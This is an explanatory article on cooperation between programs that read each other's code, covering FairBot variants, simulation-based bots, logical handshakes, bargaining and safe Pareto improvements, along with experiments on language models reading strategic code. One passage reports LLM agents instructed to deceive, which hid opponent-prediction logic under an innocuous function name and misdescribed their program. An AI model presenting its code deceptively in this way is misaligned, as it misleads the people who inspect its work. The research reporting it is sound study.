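In March 2026, the LessWrong post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* promoted a FairBot based on an idea of James Payor's. If F means "this program pays", O means "the other program pays", and □ means "it is provable that", then the original FairBot follows the rule F ↔ □O. The "Payorian" one follows F ↔ □(□F → O), meaning it pays exactly when it can prove that, given a proof of its own payment, the other program pays. Critch had argued in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* that Payor's approach shortens the proof of cooperation from about 18 lines to about 6.

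By July the post's author had realised that the Payorian program "was just the original FairBot". If O is provable, then so is □F → O, and the Payorian program pays. Conversely, if the Payorian program pays, there is a proof of □F → O. The system can check that proof, so it can prove F, and by checking the proof of F it can prove □F. Combining □F with □F → O gives a proof of O, which is the original FairBot's condition for paying. Payor's approach therefore gives a shorter proof about the same program.

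*Is there only one FairBot?*, another LessWrong post from 2026, asks whether FairBot is the only unexploitable program that cooperates with itself and considers only how its opponent treats it. A commenter who worked on the question with Claude answered yes for the simplest formulas and no for more complex ones. Their counterexample cooperates if it can prove that O, the statement that its opponent cooperates with it, is provable (□□O). This condition and FairBot's (□O) are true in the same cases if the proof system proves only truths. But PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and not with the counterexample, because it can't prove that the counterexample would refuse to cooperate with a defector. So although proof-searching programs ignore differences in how code is written, they can treat two programs differently because one is harder to prove things about.

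### Simulation with a way out

Oesterheld's "ε-grounded FairBot" returns to running the other program, but the loop can end because FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) discusses it alongside the proof-based programs.

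When two of these programs meet, each run has a probability ε of ending the chain. The probability that the chain continues past *n* runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both programs cooperate. With ε = 0.01, a chain has 100 runs on average. Filan thought this wasteful, and Oesterheld suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the runs.

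Suppose Bob submits this program at the $100 machines and Alice submits one that pays with probability *q* when it faces his. Bob's program then pays with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. Alice receives $200 when Bob's program pays and gives up $100 when hers does, so she expects

200[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − 100*q* = 200ε + (100 − 200ε)*q*.

If ε is below 1/2, this rises with *q*, so she does best by always paying, which earns her $100. If ε is above 1/2, she does best by never paying. Cooperation is therefore stable for small ε, but the program, unlike FairBot, can be slightly exploited. With ε = 0.01, a program that never pays gains an average of $2, and Bob loses an average of $1.

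Simulation has the advantage that Bob's program doesn't have to analyze Alice's. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, but another program can simply run it.

Programs using the two approaches also cooperate with each other. Let E be the statement that the ε-grounded program pays FairBot. If E is provable, FairBot pays. If FairBot pays, the ε-grounded program pays too, either outright or by copying. So □E → E, and by Löb's theorem E is provable and both pay. Oesterheld proves that the ε-grounded program, FairBot and a modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another. The modified PrudentBot accepts proof that the other program would *probably* defect against a defector, because the ε-grounded program occasionally pays one.

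In a reply to a reader, StrivingForLegibility expected a strong correspondence between repeated games and programs that respond only to each other's predicted moves. Oesterheld proved such a correspondence in 2019 for programs that respond to a single simulated move, such as the ε-grounded FairBot. FairBot plays tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, but the earlier rounds happen only in simulation.

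With three players, each program has two others to simulate. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2, so the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw a random number of imaginary rounds and then simulate all the players in the earlier rounds. Programs that share a source of randomness can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than their minimax value. If they randomise separately, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can. This limit doesn't apply to the $100 machines, because the effects of the two players' payments add up. Even with shared randomness, the programs stop with probability 1 but a small ε can make their average running time infinite, because the number of simulations grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

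## What else must hold for the programs to cooperate?

FairBot only has to determine whether the other program will cooperate. But many games have several outcomes that could count as cooperation, and even the $100 machines allow lopsided deals, so the programs may also have to choose the same outcome. StrivingForLegibility's procedure for this is the "logical handshake".

### The logical handshake

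The handshake is about joint policies, which consist of one policy for each player, such as "Alice pays and Bob pays". To choose between them, a program needs a rule for ranking outcomes by collective welfare, which StrivingForLegibility calls a social choice theory. One simple rule adds up everyone's dollars. At the machines, the total is $200 if both players pay, $100 if one does and $0 if neither does, so mutual payment ranks first.

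Each program then goes through four steps:

1. Check whether the other programs rank outcomes by the same rule.
2. Find the joint policy that ranks highest.
3. Check whether every other program will play its part of that policy.
4. If so, play its own part. Otherwise do something else, such as playing its part of the best Nash equilibrium of the original game.

The fallback at the machines is to keep the money, so a program that follows these steps correctly never pays a defector. Step 3 is circular in the same way as a meeting of two FairBots, and the author relies on the same kind of proof to resolve the circularity.

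Programs can share a ranking and still fail to cooperate if two joint policies tie for first. In Chicken, where the driver who goes first gets 2 and the other gets 1, the payoffs total 3 whichever driver goes first. If Alice's program breaks the tie in her favour and Bob's breaks it in his, they will try to carry out different policies. StrivingForLegibility therefore requires either a single best joint policy or a tie-breaking rule that the programs can see they share.

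A handshake doesn't have to include every player. Suppose three players have two policies each, which makes eight possible outcomes. If A and B share a social choice theory and C doesn't, A and B can shake hands and choose among their four joint policies as if they were one player. The game then has two players, "A×B" with four policies and C with two, and C may or may not be able to tell that this has happened. If C joins the handshake too, there is no opponent left, and the three only have to find the best of the eight outcomes. That can still be hard in larger games, because the number of joint policies grows extremely fast.

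### When the programs disagree about what is fair

Suppose that Alice's program is written to let a shared coin decide who goes first in Chicken, but Bob has submitted a program that always goes. Her best response is to give way, which gives her 1 and him 2. StrivingForLegibility argues that her program should sometimes go anyway. Both drivers get 0 if both go, so if her program goes with probability *q*, Bob expects 2(1 − *q*) and Alice expects 1 − *q*. At *q* = 1/4, Bob expects 1.5, the same as with the coin. If *q* is slightly higher, he would have done better to submit a program that accepts the coin. Alice then expects slightly over 0.25 less than if she always gave way.

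StrivingForLegibility described the complete program in an exchange with a critic on LessWrong. Alice's program first tries a handshake. If that fails, it limits Bob's expected payoff to what Alice considers fair for him, minus a small penalty, and earns as much as it can for Alice within that limit. The penalty gives Bob a reason to move towards Alice's view of fairness. Bob's program does the same to Alice, using his own view. StrivingForLegibility argues that Alice's program should sometimes refuse to best-respond because Bob chooses his program with hers in mind. If hers always gives way to a program that always goes, he does best to submit such a program and make it as obvious as possible that it always goes.

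*To Boldly Code* applies the same idea to a negotiation. AliceBot simulates a negotiation with BobBot about what each would commit to. Bob built BobBot to consult a different hypothetical game first, but BobBot analyses AliceBot's code and finds out which negotiation AliceBot will act on. BobBot will then keep an agreement only if AliceBot has given it all the relevant information, AliceBot will keep its side, and the agreement is fair by Bob's standard.

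Bob's standard favours him slightly and is equivalent to leaving Alice $48 when they split $100. Alice's protocol limits Bob to what he allows her, and a small further penalty leaves each of them with $47.98. If Bob's standard had allowed her $50, he would have received $50 too.

Together they keep $95.96 of the $100, rounded to 96 per cent efficiency in the story. They lose little because they disagree only slightly. If Bob's standard had left Alice $10, the same rule would have given each of them just under $10 and wasted about $80. StrivingForLegibility accepts such losses when the dispute is about money, but suggests that for a peace treaty, a certain but unfair agreement may be better than a 4 per cent risk of war if the program can recover its losses in later dealings.

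### Commitment races

In Chicken, a driver who is visibly committed to going can force the other to give way. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit before finding out what the other will do, a situation known as a commitment race. If both commit to going, both get 0.

The critic pointed out that a handshake requires each program to think about the other, and a player in such a race may expect to lose by thinking first. StrivingForLegibility replied that learning about Bob's commitment can't hurt Alice if her program doesn't have to give way to it. The critic answered that Bob could in turn punish anyone whose standard of fairness was too far from his own. Whether Alice's firmness worked would then depend on what each player initially believed about the other. The critic still considered logical handshakes one of the more plausible routes to coordination.

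Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about conflict between AI systems for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, makes the objection more precise in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). DiGiovanni distinguishes collective action problems, in which the players agree on which outcome they want, from bargaining problems, in which they may insist on different ones. A solution to one kind of problem does not necessarily solve the other. The prisoner's dilemma is usually a collective action problem, and Chicken is usually a bargaining problem.

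DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) discusses why two AIs might make incompatible demands even when both can make credible conditional commitments. Suppose Bob tries to avoid a clash by reading Alice's program before he chooses his own. Alice can anticipate this and add a clause that demands more if he has read it. He could instead submit a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but she can add a clause that demands more from such programs. Or he could hope that Alice reasons as he does and so will make a compatible demand. But even if they follow the same decision theory, they may model the situation differently or have different evidence. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without reading Alice's program and accept some risk of conflict.

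This exposes a gap in StrivingForLegibility's argument. Alice's willingness to refuse deters Bob only if he expects it when he writes his program, and he may have a reason not to find out whether she would refuse. For the same reason, DiGiovanni doubts that AIs will reach a Nash equilibrium when they bargain, which would require each to choose the best response to what the other actually does. StrivingForLegibility's fallback avoids one of the traps because it doesn't reward Alice for demanding more, but it wastes value whenever Alice and Bob sincerely disagree about what is fair. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases.

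### Improving on a failed bargain

Players can reduce the damage without first agreeing on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to all the players' programs that never leaves anyone worse off than the original programs would have, and sometimes leaves someone better off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) constructs such improvements from programs that can renegotiate. Each program contains a default program and a rule for replacing wasteful outcomes with better ones. The programs work out the outcome their defaults would produce. If their rules give the same replacement for that outcome, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

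In one example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. If each assistant chooses its own person's favourite by default, but both have a rule that replaces any clash with slot 3, each person gets 1 instead of 0. Neither gives up the chance of getting 3, because the rule applies only when the defaults clash. DiGiovanni adds that a program can't gain by demanding more from a renegotiating program than it would from that program's default, since this disqualifies it from the renegotiation.

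DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, renegotiation can guarantee each player a minimum payoff even if they haven't agreed in advance on a particular improvement. One assumption is that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The minimum is the player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the scheduling game, it is 1 for each person. Renegotiation can't guarantee more, because a player who is confident of getting their favourite outcome may refuse to settle for less.

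The guarantee doesn't help in a simple split of $100. Giving Bob everything is efficient, so Alice's guaranteed minimum is $0, which is also what she gets if they fail to agree. The guarantee matters more when failing to agree is worse than conceding everything, as it may be in a war.

### When programs can read code only some of the time

StrivingForLegibility shows that programs can sometimes cooperate even when they must act without seeing each other's code. Alice and Bob each submit a program, and a coin flip then determines which game the programs play. On heads, they play at the $100 machines without seeing each other's code. On tails, they can read each other's code and play an ultimatum game for $1,000. One program, chosen by another coin flip, proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both players get nothing.

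On tails, AliceBot can work out what BobBot would have done on heads. It settles for $500 if BobBot would have paid and demands more otherwise. BobBot's choice at the machines can therefore affect what Bob receives in a game played only if the machines are not used.

Let *p* be the probability that the programs play at the machines. If both programs would pay there and would otherwise split the $1,000 equally, Alice expects 100*p* + 500(1 − *p*). If only Alice's would pay, she loses $100 at the machines and needs some extra amount *X* from the split to expect the same total:

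−100*p* + (500 + *X*)(1 − *p*) = 100*p* + 500(1 − *p*),

which gives *X* = 200*p*/(1 − *p*).

With a fair coin, *X* is $200. StrivingForLegibility says that Alice runs out of leverage at *p* = 5/6, when *X* reaches $1,000, the whole amount available. But Alice already receives $500 in the equal split, so she can demand at most $500 more, and *X* reaches that limit at *p* = 5/7.

The figure of 5/6 is correct, but for a different reason. If Bob keeps his money at the machines, he gains $100 there but risks losing his $500 share of the split. He does better by paying as long as 100*p* is less than 500(1 − *p*), or *p* is below 5/6. The table shows both limits in dollars, and its last two columns are averages over the two games.

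| Chance of playing at the machines | Extra Alice needs from the split | Bob's gain from not paying | Most that Alice can make him lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 5/7 | 500 | 71 | 143 |
| 3/4 | 600 | 75 | 125 |
| 5/6 | 1,000 | 83 | 83 |

When *p* is between 5/7 and 5/6, Alice can still give Bob a reason to pay, but she can't fully make up her loss if he doesn't. For a split of *S* dollars, the upper limit on *p* is *S*/(*S* + 400) for her to make up her loss fully and *S*/(*S* + 200) for Bob to have a reason to pay.

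Even when Alice can demand full compensation, she receives it only on average. If the coin lands heads and BobBot keeps Bob's money, she loses $100 and the split never takes place. AliceBot is therefore exploitable, unlike FairBot. For players who want certainty, StrivingForLegibility suggests collateral, something both players value and Alice can take if Bob doesn't pay. The calculation also assumes that BobBot accepts a smaller share when AliceBot demands compensation. If BobBot insists on $500 regardless, the programs have a bargaining problem again.

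### Can language models read strategic code?

StrivingForLegibility describes programs that can read each other as having "mutual telepathy". Experiments with language models show a more limited ability to read programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To check that the models weren't relying on helpful names, the researchers also removed the comments and disguised the programs' names. In a harder version, they replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

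The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, correctly predicted 87.6 per cent of the original programs, 88.0 per cent of those with disguised names and 84.2 per cent of those with meaningless strings. Asking models to reason step by step made them considerably more accurate. Mistral Small, for example, improved from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent on the original code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

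These were 2025 models, so newer ones may do better. But the task was easier than FairBot's, because the opponent was fixed and didn't read code. At the $100 machines, if a program paid whenever it predicted payment, and mistook 12 per cent of defectors for cooperators, it would lose an average of $12 per defector.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the Kimi-K2 model write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, the agents saw their opponent's previous code and the results so far, then wrote new programs. These programs played ten rounds of a game and could read each other's current code as they played. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped.

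In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and relied more on variants of tit for tat. They examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents kept adapting to each other, but mainly between stages, which a one-shot game wouldn't allow. The results are therefore weaker evidence about cooperation through readable code than about cooperation through repeated play.

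Readable code can also mislead. In the Coin Game, where players compete to collect coins on a grid, one deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move while presenting its program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". It planned to include a decoy function to support this impression, but the final program left that out and made the predictions in a function with an innocuous name. Overall, deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. But in simulations where successful types of agent spread through a population, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over.

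Another experiment tested a looser version of CliqueBot. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that would cooperate with similar programs, without letting the two players coordinate. The programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves over ten matches of 20 rounds. But the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat when the code was hard to interpret, so similarity may not explain all the cooperation. It also suggested counting words such as "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT", a check that a defector could easily fool.

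### Learned parameters instead of code

Neural networks pose a further difficulty, because their behaviour depends on learned numbers, called parameters, which are much harder to interpret than ordinary code. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a simplified case in which each player chooses one number, θ. Player *i* cooperates with probability

*pᵢ* = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ),

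where θⱼ is the other player's number and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The coupling, γ, measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. If it is zero, neither responds.

Each player repeatedly adjusts their own number to increase their own payoff. Suppose Alice and Bob use this system at the $100 machines and start out equally likely to pay. If Alice raises her number slightly, her probability of paying rises by a small amount δ, which costs her 100δ dollars. Bob's probability rises by γδ, which earns her 200γδ dollars. She therefore gains if γ is greater than 1/2, even though she cares only about her own money.

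Todorov and colleagues derive the threshold for any symmetric game with two players and two moves, provided that R + T − P − S is positive:

γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

Here R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. The formula applies when both players start with a chance of cooperating near one-half. For the prisoner's dilemma used in the experiments, with R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0, the threshold is 3/7. In simulations of four games, players switched from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating near the predicted thresholds.

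Learning can move towards cooperation without reaching a stable outcome. With γ = 0.7, well above the threshold, players who had reached the highest allowed numbers could each still gain about 1 point by switching to a lower one. With γ = 1.5, neither could gain by switching, so cooperation was an equilibrium.

In these simulations, the researchers fixed how strongly the players responded to each other, whereas a program's author can choose whether the program responds at all. Todorov and colleagues came closer to that choice in a version with small neural networks, where the players also learned how strongly to respond. Players that started out responding strongly to each other reached outcomes with high combined payoffs, but those that started with no response did not reliably learn to cooperate.
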